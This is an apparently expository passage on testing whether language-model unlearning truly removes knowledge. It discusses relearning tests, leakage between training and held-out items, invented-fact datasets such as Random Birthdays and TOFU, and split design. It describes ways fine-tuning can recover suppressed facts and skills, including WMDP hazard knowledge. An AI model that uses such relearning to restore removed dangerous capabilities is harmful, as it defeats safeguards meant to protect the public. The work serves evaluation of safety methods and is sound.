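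A keyword filter takes minutes to write, and anyone can see why it deleted a question. But it finds only the phrases on its list. A filter for "What is the output" misses "What does this program print?" and wrongly catches "What is the output of the Haber process?", a fact question whose answer is ammonia. The tester can improve the list by reading a sample of the surviving questions, adding phrases from any skill questions the filter missed, and running it again.

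Template mining finds repeated forms without a list. In a simple version, a program replaces every number and name with a blank and counts how often each resulting sentence occurs. All 1,620 items about x become the same sentence. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a looser version that replaces each word with its grammatical role and measures how far two sequences of roles overlap. Their main measure was edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

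similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

"Add 12 and 7" becomes "Add 36 and 9" with three substitutions. Both texts have 12 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. "Add 12 and 7" and "What is 12 + 7?" ask for the same sum, but they are 11 edits apart and the longer has 15 characters, so their similarity is only 0.27.

Edit distance and template mining detect shared wording, but items with the same wording don't always test the same skill. All the items in Years open with the same question, so a filter that deleted every repeated template would delete nearly the whole dataset, even though knowing one date rarely helps with another. These methods are therefore better for grouping items for a person to read than for deciding what to delete. If one procedure answers every item in a group, the tester can keep one item, or none if the procedure also answers items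 elsewhere in the set.

### Same wording, different authors

Shared wording can affect an unlearning test even when it gives away no answers. Yoon and colleagues showed this with TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors. They started with a version of the language model Llama 2 that had learned the whole dataset, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tested it on items that asked for an author's full name. For example, one item gives a birthplace (Kuwait City) and a birth date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

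They then retrained the unlearned model on one of two sets. The same-topic set contained all the other questions about the authors in the test items, such as where they were born and what they wrote. The same-form set contained full-name questions in nearly the same words as the test items, but about authors the model had not unlearned. The average edit similarity to the test items was 0.23 for the same-topic set and 0.45 for the same-form set. The same-form set was also much more similar by measures using grammatical roles and sentence structure.

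Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so the forget set's answers become less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats those answers as bad examples and pushes their probability below what the original model gave them. SCRUB alternates between moving the model away from its original behaviour on the forget set and pulling it back towards that behaviour on the retain set.

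Training on the same-form set recovered more names under all three methods. In the comparison where exact figures are given, the same-topic set recovered none at any of four checkpoints, while the same-form set recovered 20% after 11 training steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. The rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten test items, so the difference between 70% and 80% is probably a single author. The difference between 0% and 70% is much too large to dismiss that way. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but training on the same-form set brought all of them back.

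Neither set taught the model the names. When Yoon and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had never seen the ten authors, it stayed at 0% with both sets. The recovered names must therefore have come from what was left in the unlearned model's weights.

The failure of the same-topic set is surprising because its questions contain the authors' names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. A person who had read that could make a good guess at the test item, which gives the city and asks for the name. The models didn't connect the two, so the same-topic set recovered less, even though its questions would help a person more.

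Yoon and colleagues attribute the results to how unlearning affected the stock phrases that open the answers to the name questions, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had mostly made these phrases less likely, while leaving the names largely intact. When the researchers supplied the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on name questions about other authors makes the phrase likely again, and the model then completes it with the right name.

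If this explanation is right, unlearning with varied wording should hide the names better. Yoon and colleagues had a language model reword each name question in the forget set differently, which lowered the average similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, the same-form set no longer recovered any names, and neither did supplying the opening phrase.

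The main comparison doesn't fully separate wording from the kind of question. The same-form set matches the test items both in its sentences and in the answer required, which is the name that goes with a birthplace and a date. A stricter experiment would add name questions in varied wording, and questions with the same wording that require a different kind of answer. The test with the supplied phrase is the best evidence that wording matters by itself, because it involved no retraining.

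Yoon and colleagues also tested knowledge that a model had learned in its original training. They made the model unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then asked it ten questions such as "What is Grimmauld Place?" Retraining on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is 221B Baker Street?", raised scores substantially. Retraining on descriptive paragraphs about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the paragraphs wholly or partly answered five of the ten questions. A language model graded the answers, and some scores after retraining on the questions were higher than the original model's. This suggests that part of the gain came from learning to write better answers to such questions, not from recovering knowledge.

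### The earlier explanation from topic

Before this study, researchers mostly attributed such recovery to topic. In *BLUR*, an unlearning benchmark, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) had retrained unlearned models on texts at three distances from the forgotten subject. For Harry Potter, the closest text was about Harry, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the last was Lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text. They made similar sets for WMDP and for RWKU, a collection of questions about famous people.

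They measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared after retraining. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer. The table gives their scores for gradient ascent and the edit similarities Yoon and colleagues later calculated between each text and the forgotten material.

| Subject | Retraining text | Score after retraining | Edit similarity |
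|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter (0.29 before retraining) | Harry Potter | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| | Wizards and magic | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| | Lorem ipsum | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| WMDP (0.12 before) | Closely related text | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| | General biology | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| | Lorem ipsum | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Famous people (0.18 before) | Films and celebrities | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | Car brands | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| | Lorem ipsum | 0.16 | 0.19 |

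In these results, retraining on closer texts recovered more, and Hu and colleagues concluded that relevance can affect how well retraining works. But their results for famous people with NPO fit this pattern less well, because text about car brands scored slightly higher than text about films and celebrities (0.26 against 0.25).

Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the comparison. Hu and colleagues had trained for one pass through each text, so models trained on longer texts received more training. They had also measured recovery only at the end, although it rose and fell during training. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps, tested the model after each step and kept the best score. The advantage of closely related text then largely disappeared. General text on the retain-set topics did nearly as well in many cases, and for Harry Potter even Lorem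 ipsum recovered about as much as the other two kinds of text.

This re-analysis is good evidence that BLUR overstated the effect of topic, but weaker evidence for the effect of form. The similarities in the table all lie between 0.18 and 0.23, whereas the two sets of questions about invented authors differed by 0.22. Yoon and colleagues point out that the three Harry Potter texts had similar edit similarity and similar recovery, but texts that hardly differ in form can't show much about what form does. The evidence for an effect of form therefore comes mainly from the questions about invented authors.

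### Choosing the form of T and V

Matching form does not leak information between items, because the model that had never seen the authors learned nothing useful from either set. In an unlearning test it helps, because it brings out more of what unlearning has only hidden. A tester who had retrained Yoon and colleagues' model only on the same-topic questions would have seen no recovery and might have wrongly concluded that the names were gone.

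Testers should therefore keep the form fixed when they compare unlearning methods, so that differences in wording don't cause differences in recovery. To find out whether any knowledge remains, they should also try several forms of T and report the recovery rate for each. The report should include examples of the unlearning text, the items in T and the items in V, because the form of all three can matter.

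In another of Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the form of the unlearned text mattered more than the form of the test questions. They made a model unlearn a review article about an enzyme that regulates blood pressure. One retraining set copied the article's sentences but replaced the words that answered the test questions with unrelated ones, so that the enzyme cut a "meadow lattice" into a "thunder sextile". The other copied the sentence structure of the test questions. Retraining on the first set recovered much more and almost fully restored the lost answers after about 24 steps. However, only the first set kept the enzyme's name, so topic may have contributed.

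Deeb and Roger unlearned facts using plain sentences, then switched to multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of asking for it. When they compared formats on WMDP-Deduped, plain sentences gave the best balance across unlearning methods. But gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, did best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple-choice questions.

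A model can also learn cues such as option length from a shared multiple-choice format, so the tester still needs a naive model as a control. Using many items from one template makes a score look more precise than it is.

### Comparing how fast models relearn a skill

Deleting skill questions makes RTT valid for the remaining facts, but the result no longer covers skills. A model could pass a test on WMDP-Deduped and still trace programs as well as before. Deeb and Roger concede this limit for abilities such as coding.

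The alternative is to let the items leak and measure the leakage with a control. The tester trains two models on the same examples of the skill, one that has unlearned it and one that never had it. Both can learn the procedure from the examples, so learning it doesn't show that the unlearned model had kept any of the skill. But if the unlearned model learns much faster, it probably still had part of it. Deeb and Roger found that earlier tests of relearning speed lacked the baseline that the never-taught model provides.

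Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this comparison on arithmetic. They generated a million problems, using whole numbers from 1 to 50 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 20 for multiplication and division. Some were equations and others were templated stories, such as one that gives Emma 8 marbles and Jack 13 and asks for the total. They trained two models from scratch for 1,000 steps, each with about 300 million weights. One trained on all four operations mixed with ordinary English text. The other trained on the same mix, but with more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

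They then trained the first model to imitate the never-taught one until their outputs were nearly identical. Judged only by its answers, this was in effect ideal unlearning. As a further control, they trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the never-taught model in the same way. They then taught all three models multiplication and division for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, testing every five steps. At each test they compared the best accuracy each model had reached at any learning rate.

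The model that had once known multiplication and division relearned them much faster than the never-taught model. The imitator that started from random weights learned them at about the same speed as the never-taught model. Since all three had behaved almost identically beforehand, the difference must come from the weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Korean text as the knowledge to forget and English text as the knowledge to keep.

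Ordinary unlearning methods also left the skill in place. Before unlearning, the model got 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems right and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. A method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over possible outputs on the forget set, reduced accuracy to 1.3% on multiplication and division and 79.5% on addition and subtraction. Despite this near-zero accuracy on multiplication and division, the model relearned them much faster than the never-taught model did. Lee and colleagues also distilled the unlearned model, training a new model from random weights to imitate it, and the new model relearned considerably more slowly.

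The final accuracy would be hard to interpret without the control, a model that was never taught the arithmetic. In the discussion under the blog post version of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers notes that even this model reached 50% after relearning. A tester who saw only an unlearned model climb from 1% to 50% might conclude that the skill had been hidden rather than removed, even though a model that never had the skill does equally well.

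To put a method on a scale between ordinary unlearning and never having learned the skill, Lee and colleagues calculate its robustness:

robustness = (P_method − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_never − P_unlearned)

Each P is a model's performance on the forgotten skill after the same relearning. Suppose the never-taught model reaches 50%, an ordinarily unlearned model 80%, and a model unlearned with a new method 65%. The new method's robustness is (65 − 80) ÷ (50 − 80) = 0.5, so it closes half of the gap. The result depends on when the tester stops training, because with enough training all three models will master the skill and the gap will disappear. Plotting accuracy throughout relearning avoids choosing a single stopping point.

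It is less clear that the skill was multiplication. There are only 400 ways to multiply two whole numbers from 1 to 20, so the first model could have memorized the table during its original training, and the held-out problems would not have exposed this. The comparison of speeds still shows that something useful remained, whether a procedure or a table. Some of the advantage might also come from practice with large numbers. Sums of numbers up to 50 never exceed 100, while products of numbers up to 20 go up to 400, and the never-taught model's training data included such numbers only in English text.

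Slow relearning is also weaker evidence than fast relearning. Unlearning may damage a model in a way that slows all learning, and Deeb and Roger point out that some methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult. A tester can check for general damage by comparing how quickly both models learn an unrelated skill, but this would not detect a method that slows relearning of the forgotten skill alone.

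The largest obstacle is the cost of training the never-taught model from scratch on data without the skill. This is feasible for a model with 300 million weights but very expensive for a leading model. When Lee and colleagues moved on to WMDP, they used Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights, and compared unlearning methods with each other instead of with a never-taught model. Such a comparison can show which method makes relearning slowest, but not whether any of them removed the skill.

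## Inventing random facts

No existing model has learned a fact that somebody invents today, whereas producing a model that never learned a particular skill is expensive. If a tester invents a person called Aidan Li and randomly picks 1965 as the birth year, no model can have learned that year until the tester trains it on the fact. If the tester draws every invented person's birth year separately, learning the other years doesn't help a model predict Li's.

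Answers drawn separately at random are independent in groups of any size, so the answers in T carry 0 bits of information about the answers in V, however many items T contains. A model that never learned the facts in V will average 25% on its four-choice items, whatever it learns from T. Filtering can't guarantee this independence, because it compares items only two at a time.

### A recipe

Birth years are the simplest case:

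1. Draw full names from lists of first names and surnames, without replacement, so that no name occurs twice.
2. For each name, draw four different years between 1930 and 1999, all equally likely, without looking at the name.
3. Pick one of the four at random as the year of birth. The other three are the wrong options.
4. Shuffle the options separately for each item, so that the right answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D whatever the letters of the other items.
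5. Divide the items between T and V at random.

Repeated names are easy to create by accident. If a program draws names for 785 items, with replacement, from the 100,000 combinations of 500 first names and 200 surnames, about three of the 307,720 pairs of items will share a name. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses a safer method, drawing without replacement from the 160 million combinations of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names. The tester should also delete the names of famous people, because a model that already knows the real person's birthday may have trouble learning the invented one.

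If each birth year is drawn independently of the name, the name gives no clue to the year. An Ethel is as likely to have been born in 1995 as in 1932, so a model that guesses from when a name was popular does no better than chance.

The wrong options need as much care as the right one because they can reveal it. Suppose a tester makes each wrong year by moving the right year a few years earlier or later, with equal probability. The right year will then be the second earliest of the four in 3/8 of the items. A model can learn this pattern from T and score 37.5% on V without knowing anyone's birth year. Close options are useful for real events, which a model may be able to date roughly, but they don't help here because a model can't have a rough idea of when an invented person was born.

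Answer options can also differ in kind. In *FictionalQA* (2025), a set of questions about invented events, one item has the options "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". If a question with these options asks for a person, only "Thomas Bright" fits. The language model Llama 3.1 often ranked an easily eliminated option among its top two, so such options don't help every model equally. The tester therefore has no reliable chance level to compare a score with.

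When some values are more common than others, drawing the right and wrong options from the same list can still leave a cue. Suppose apple is the favourite fruit of half of all invented people and quince the favourite of a tenth. If the tester draws the right answer first and then a different fruit as the wrong option, apple will be right in 64% of the items that offer apple and quince. Training on T teaches the model that apple is common, which raises its accuracy on V. Step 3 avoids this by choosing the right answer only after all the options are set, so each option is equally likely to be right.

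The facts stay unknown only until someone publishes them. A tester who keeps the program that generated them can make a new set for each new model in seconds.

### Why the answer key should not be balanced exactly

An answer key in which each letter is correct exactly equally often makes the items' answers depend on each other, although it also prevents a model from benefiting from a bias toward A.

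Suppose ten items have two options each, A is right for exactly five, and the items are split evenly between T and V. If A is right for four of the items in T, it can be right for only one in V. The correct letters in T therefore help predict those in V, although the items share no facts. Averaged over all possible splits, a model that always chose the more common letter in T would score 36% on V, and one that always chose the less common letter would score 64%. Fine-tuning is more likely to teach the more common letter, so the score would usually be slightly below chance.

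The effect shrinks as the set grows but doesn't vanish. With 800 four-choice items, 640 of them in T, a model that always chose the most common letter in T would average about 21% on V instead of 25%. Few models have that strong a preference, so the effect on a real score will be smaller. If the tester draws each letter independently, a model with any such preference would average exactly 25% on V.

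Even if the letter of each correct answer is chosen independently, the letters can be uneven in V by chance. If this is a problem, a tester can ask every held-out item four times, with the right option in each position once. This balances the letters within each item without linking the items to each other.

### When a language model writes the facts

A language model can write invented biographies that read more naturally than filled-in templates, but it doesn't choose their contents at random. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 for 50 fictitious authors without specifying anything about them. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and August and 1975 were especially common as the birth month and year. Their book titles often contained "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". If a tester split such a set into T and V, a model trained on T could get many of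 the birth years in V right by answering 1975.

For the final dataset, Maini and colleagues chose each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations themselves. They took keywords for the book titles from a list of real books in each genre. GPT-4 then wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors, and the results were much more varied.

However, GPT-4 was also instructed to base each name on the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so the names give hints about all three. Yoon and colleagues quote a test item about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who comes from Kuwait City. Another author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, comes from Taipei. A model that had not been trained on either author could still match them to their cities. If names and birthplaces had been drawn independently, Al-Kuwaiti would have been as likely to come from Taipei as from Kuwait City. GPT-4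 was also instructed to make book titles consistent with the author's genre, so an item in T that lists an author's books may help with an item in V that asks what the author writes.

These links do little harm in the test that TOFU was made for. Maini and colleagues compared each model that was meant to forget everything about certain authors with one that had learned only about the other authors, and both models can guess from a name. The links become a problem when a tester divides the questions about one author between T and V, or treats every correct answer as evidence of stored knowledge.

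Another difficulty is that one of TOFU's measures can give wrong answers high scores. The measure, like BLUR's, is the share of the correct answer's words that the model repeats in order. Before fine-tuning on facts about the authors, Llama 2 scored 0.36 and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, scored 0.44. Afterwards they scored 0.98 and 0.87. The answers repeat much of the question, so the first two scores don't mean that the models could guess a third or more of the facts. One correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that ends the same sentence with "Romance" gets the fact wrong but scores 0.8. Random facts are easier to score as multiple-choice items, or by checking only for the value.

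Some later datasets let a program choose the facts and use a language model only for the wording. For *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 250 people to test unlearning across languages. Each person has a unique name from Faker, a library that generates made-up personal data. Each also has 20 independent attributes, such as a hobby or a favourite fruit, which the program draws from fixed lists. GPT-5.4-mini improved the English questions and translated them into 11 other languages. Human reviewers checked that every question asked for the intended attribute and that the translations kept their meaning. A name may suggest a country, but it carries no information about the person's hobby.

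Researchers have used similar biographies to study how models store knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives each person a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. It calls the facts "atomic", meaning that none can be derived from the others. A program that generates biographies can easily break this property. For example, if it placed everyone's workplace in the city of their employer's headquarters, you could infer the city where one person works from a colleague's biography.

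Drawing attributes independently can produce unlikely people. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) draws each part of a name and each attribute separately, and accepts that the combinations are sometimes unrealistic. It argues that they won't confuse a model trained from scratch, which has learned no patterns that they contradict. A model already trained on much of the web has learned such patterns, and may take longer to learn an improbable biography. A set with only one attribute per person, such as a birth year, mostly avoids the problem.

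The same method works for things other than people. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) invented cities, countries, drugs and diseases with a program that builds names letter by letter, following the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers removed any names that matched entries in reference databases or turned up in web searches, then paired the rest at random. They can't guarantee that no model has seen these names, they note, because nobody can search all the training data. This matters less for a probe set than it might seem, because even if an invented drug name did appear on some obscure page, the page wouldn't link it to the disease later assigned to it at random.

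Other sets are inspected for shared information after they are written. For *The Future of Facts* (2026), a language model wrote 150 facts about subjects such as politics, religion and medicine. The researchers read a sample to look for leakage between facts and used a program to search for repeated names. A name search will find two facts about the same invented politician, but it can't detect a habit like GPT-4's preference for 1975, which links facts that share no names.

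*SynthWorlds* (2025) deliberately includes some cues in the names it invents. It tells a language model that an invented thing's name probably contains the names of related things, and gives the example of a university in a city called Cycle Ridge. Real universities are often named after their city, but a question asking where such a university is would be worthless in a probe set because the name contains the answer.

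### Random Birthdays and its repeated names

Deeb and Roger took the idea of inventing people from TOFU, but their dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with randomly generated years of birth. In one item, the question is when Aidan Li was born, and the options are 1961, 1958, 1965 and 1994. They included Random Birthdays to be certain that at least one of their datasets consisted of independent facts. Like Years, it has five parts of 157 items.

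No model knew these facts, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to Llama 3 by fine-tuning. They then applied three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The random incorrect answers method trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as fact, for example that Aidan Li was born in 1958. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity in some layers when it reads text on the forgotten subject, but not when it reads other text.

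In the first version of the dataset, a few names occurred more than once with different birth years. RTT appeared to recover the unlearned facts, as it had with the three sets of real facts, so nothing looked wrong. Then a reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICLR asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates, replaced them with new names and years, and reran the experiments. The recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers but stayed high for RMU.

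A recovery rate of 35% is close to the floor, which is about 25% if the original model answers nearly every item correctly after learning the facts. In that case, RTT would have restored about 13% of the above-chance accuracy. A naive model trained on T reached as much as 31.2% on V, so these results are close to complete removal.

Leakage from the repeated names can't explain the first result. If Aidan Li appears in T with 1965 and in V with 1936, training on T teaches a year that is wrong for V. Even if the repeats had helped, there were too few to explain the result, since ten held-out items going from guesses to always being answered correctly would raise accuracy on the 157 items by only about five points.

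The repeated names may instead have changed how the model stored all the facts. This is conjecture, since Deeb and Roger report the change without giving a cause. A model can't be fully confident in two birth years for one name, so the contradictory sentences would have kept changing its weights after it had learned the other facts. That might have spread traces of those facts to parts of the model that unlearning didn't reach.

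Unlearning may also have been weaker on the first version. Deeb and Roger adjusted each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, which could have led to different settings for the two versions. Luck is a less likely cause, since the low recovery recurred over several rounds of teaching and unlearning. Putting a known number of repeated names back into the set would easily test whether they caused the difference.

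The corrected result makes RTT more credible as a test, because there are now two cases in which it recovered little. Until then, RTT had recovered most of the facts in every dataset, and it is hard to trust a measurement that always gives the same result.

The high recovery after RMU suggests that RTT can recover random facts that are still in the weights, and so does an experiment in which Deeb and Roger made sure that the facts survived. They taught Llama 3 random birthdays by changing only the first 16 of its 32 layers, until it got 98% right. Then they locked those layers and applied gradient difference to the other 16. The weights that stored the birthdays could not change, so unlearning could only hide the facts.

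The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy fell to 32% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set. RTT brought accuracy on the forget set back to 92%. These figures come from the first version of the paper, but RTT still recovered the facts after the correction. This doesn't prove that RTT would recover every hidden birthday, since other methods may hide facts in ways that are harder to reverse.

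### Whether taught facts are easier to remove

Because nobody has published the invented facts, the tester has to teach them to the model, nearly always by fine-tuning it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. The corrected results suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, since RTT recovered at least 88% for the real facts under every method. If so, a test on invented facts could make an unlearning method look better than it is.

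In a public discussion of the correction, a reader asked whether the birthdays were easy to unlearn because they were invented or because the model had learned them through fine-tuning, and whether scattering them through the pretraining text would make them harder to unlearn. One of the researchers replied that it was probably a bit of both. Earlier work had found it surprisingly difficult to plant invented facts in a model through pretraining, which suggests that the content matters. But models do memorize arbitrary strings, such as phone numbers, after seeing them only a few times in pretraining, and other work had found the effects of fine-tuning easy to reverse, which suggests that fine-tuning matters too. The researcher guessed that fine-tuning accounted for most of the difference, but no experiment had compared the two directly.

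A commenter later argued that the content of the birthday facts explained their low recovery. Random birthdays have nothing to do with each other, so the model must memorize each one in isolation, which could make them easier to remove and could keep retraining on some from reviving the rest. The researcher found this plausible but pointed out that the exact years of historical events are also nearly unrelated to each other. If isolation were the cause, recovery should be lowest for the birthdays, somewhat higher for Years, and higher still for the two sets of exam-style questions. Instead, it was low for the birthdays and about equally high for the other three sets.

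This is a good reply to the first half of the argument, but it isn't decisive, because real events have connections that invented birthdays lack, such as the one between Franco's death and Juan Carlos's accession. The second half fits poorly with the experiment on locked layers, in which retraining on some random birthdays also restored others.

Part of the evidence that fine-tuning is shallow comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, which found that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that alters how the model uses its existing abilities, and a little further training can restore an ability the wrapper hides. But a wrapper around existing abilities can't contain a random fact such as Aidan Li's birthday, so a model that learns one must have gained new information in its weights. The study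 provides little evidence about how firmly the weights hold that information.

TOFU is a partial counterexample. Its facts also come from fine-tuning, yet none of the four basic methods Maini and colleagues tested unlearned them well. When the forget set was 1% of the data, a statistical test could distinguish the unlearned models from one never trained on the forget set. With larger forget sets, some models passed the test but could no longer answer other questions properly. But the test detects any difference in the probabilities the models assign to right and wrong answers, so a model can fail it because unlearning distorted those probabilities, even if nobody could extract the facts.

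Two later comparisons found the same difference between taught and pretrained knowledge. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared four unlearning methods with five editing methods, which are designed to change individual facts in a model. The basic unlearning methods seemed to do better on knowledge from fine-tuning, while the editing methods did better on knowledge from pretraining. Whether taught facts are easier to remove may therefore depend on the method.

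Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, used fine-tuning to teach two image question-answering models about synthetic faces and fictitious landmarks. They then applied negative preference optimization, with the same settings, to this taught knowledge and to the models' pretrained knowledge of real faces and landmarks. Accuracy on the taught knowledge collapsed during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

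They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let γ be the amount by which a model's score on the target knowledge must fall, and let the cost be the resulting drop in its score on other knowledge. For taught facts the cost can be zero, because restoring the weights from before the teaching removes the facts and nothing else. For pretrained facts no such copy exists, and under certain assumptions

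cost ≥ μγ² ÷ (2K²) − ε₀γ ÷ K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants set by those assumptions. The right-hand side is positive only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀ ÷ μ, so the result applies once the required forgetting is large enough. It then grows roughly with the square of γ.

The result for taught facts shows that a solution without side effects exists, but not that an unlearning method will find it. Random Birthdays may have made this solution easy to find because its retain set, taken from a collection of exam questions called MMLU, contained no invented people. A method could therefore satisfy both of its goals by undoing the teaching. In the experiment with locked layers, where the model had to keep some invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger needed many attempts before unlearning worked, though the locked layers probably contributed to that difficulty too.

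In each of these comparisons, the facts taught after pretraining were invented and the pretrained facts were real, so none of them separates the effect of a fact's content from the effect of the stage at which the model learned it. Two experiments would separate these effects. A tester could find real but obscure facts that a model doesn't know, teach them by fine-tuning, and see whether they are as easy to remove as random birthdays. Or the tester could mix invented facts into a small model's pretraining text, as studies using invented biographies already do, and then try to remove them.

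A third possible cause is how the training text presents the facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) taught models the same facts in different ways, then tried to remove some of them. Unlearning worked better when the model had seen each fact in several wordings. Pretraining repeats well-known facts in many wordings, so this effect alone would make real facts easier to remove, which is the opposite of what happened. But unlearning also worked better when the facts to forget and the facts to keep were in separate passages. Each random birthday has its own short sentence, while a web page that mentions the accession of Juan Carlos is likely to contain many other facts that the model should keep.

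Testers can check this without any pretraining. They could teach one model a list of birthdays in single sentences and another the same birthdays within longer biographies whose other details belong to the retain set. If the birthdays in the biographies were much harder to remove, part of the difference between invented and real facts would come from the surrounding text. Until someone settles the question, a low recovery rate on invented facts is weak evidence that the same method would remove real ones, and reports of such tests should include the sentences used to teach the facts.

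## Splitting by category, by entity and by what can be deduced

Keeping each embedding cluster on one side of the split is a form of group splitting, in which the tester decides which items belong together and puts each whole group in T or in V. Embedding clusters depend on wording, but the tester can also group items by subject, by the people and places in them, or by the facts that imply their answers.

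### Splitting by category

Deeb and Roger merged the 58 subsets of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, into ten categories that they expected to share little information. They used four categories for T, one for V and the other five as the retain set. For example, knowing the answer to their MMLU item about the resistance of a coil in an electrical meter doesn't help with the one about whether Bill Clinton was a "transformational" leader, or vice versa.

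*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reuses the categories. Its forget set covers geography, culture, chemistry, business and STEM, and its retain set covers health, history, law, philosophy and the social sciences.

These names suggest that some overlap remains. Chemistry is separate from STEM, which presumably includes physics. If STEM is in T and chemistry is V, a physics item on the number of protons in a carbon atom would reveal the answer to a chemistry item on carbon's atomic number, since both answers are six.

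The forget set and the retain set can also share facts. A biology item might ask which organ produces insulin, and a medical item might ask which organ the immune system attacks in type 1 diabetes. Both answers are the pancreas. If biology is in the forget set and medicine is in the retain set, a method such as gradient difference trains the model on medical questions during unlearning, which helps preserve an answer the model should lose. If the biology item is in V, the unlearning would then look weaker than it was.

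Test-taking habits carry over between any two subjects. If "All of the above" is usually right when it is an option, a model can learn this from business questions and apply it to chemistry questions. The recovery rate only partly corrects for this, because the original model already knows most of the answers and so gains less from the habit.

### Retraining on every combination of folds

Qian and colleagues randomly divided each of their forget sets into two, three or four parts, called folds, then retrained the unlearned model on some folds and measured its accuracy on the others. They did this for every combination except no folds and all folds, which gives 2^k − 2 combinations for k folds (2, 6 or 14). Random folds don't keep related items together, so any leakage in the set remains, but trying every combination reveals something that may not show up in a single split.

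The method they were testing, layered unlearning, removes the folds in stages. With three folds, it first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The aim is to make the model suppress the folds by separate mechanisms, so that retraining on one doesn't restore the rest.

After ordinary RMU on Years, retraining on any one fold brought accuracy on each of the others to between 54% and 58%. After the layered version, retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 50%, but retraining on C brought accuracy on A to only 29%, close to chance. A tester who retrained on C and tested on A would have reported almost complete removal, while one who did the reverse would have reported that much of the knowledge survived.

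Testers who split by category should therefore also vary which categories go in T and which in V. There are 30 ways to divide five forget categories between T and V, and five of them put a single category in V. Deeb and Roger averaged over two random choices of V. That is enough for methods that treat all items alike, but it could miss a one-way barrier like this one.

### Splitting by person or place

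Two items about the same person often have more information in common than two items on the same subject. An entity split puts every item about a given person, place or other named thing on the same side. Such a split might have helped with the invented authors whose held-out questions became easier after fine-tuning, since some of them may have had questions on both sides.

Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026) describe a large example in *IRC-Bench*. Each item is a passage based on an oral-history interview, with one name removed that the model has to supply. The 25,136 items have 12,337 different entities as answers. The researchers put 70% of the entities in the training set, 10% in a development set for tuning and 20% in the test set, and put each item in the same set as its entity. They then compared the three lists of entities and found that no entity was on more than one. This check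 takes a few lines of code, but it works only if each entity has a single identifier. A program that compares names would treat Lily Evans and Lily Potter, the same character in the Harry Potter books, as two people.

The check compares only the answers, so a training passage can still mention a test entity. For example, the passage about Rosa Parks omits her name but mentions the Montgomery bus boycott. If that passage were in the training set and the boycott were a test entity, the training set would contain the boycott's name, place and date, but the two sets of answers would still not overlap. The items also come from only 1,994 interviews, about 13 items per interview, so passages from one person's life can appear in both the training and test sets. A stricter split would also put all items from an interview in the same set.

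Training can raise accuracy on the test set even when the two sets share no entities. The language model Llama 3.1 named 13.9% of the test entities exactly before fine-tuning on the training set and 38.9% after. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the gain to learning the task's format, practice in combining clues and a better sense of what type of entity to name. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to only 17.8%, so format probably accounts for a small part of the gain. The model must have known most of these entities already, and training on other entities made it better at identifying them. This effect is one reason to give the original model the same retraining as the unlearned model in an unlearning test.

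### Facts that follow from other facts

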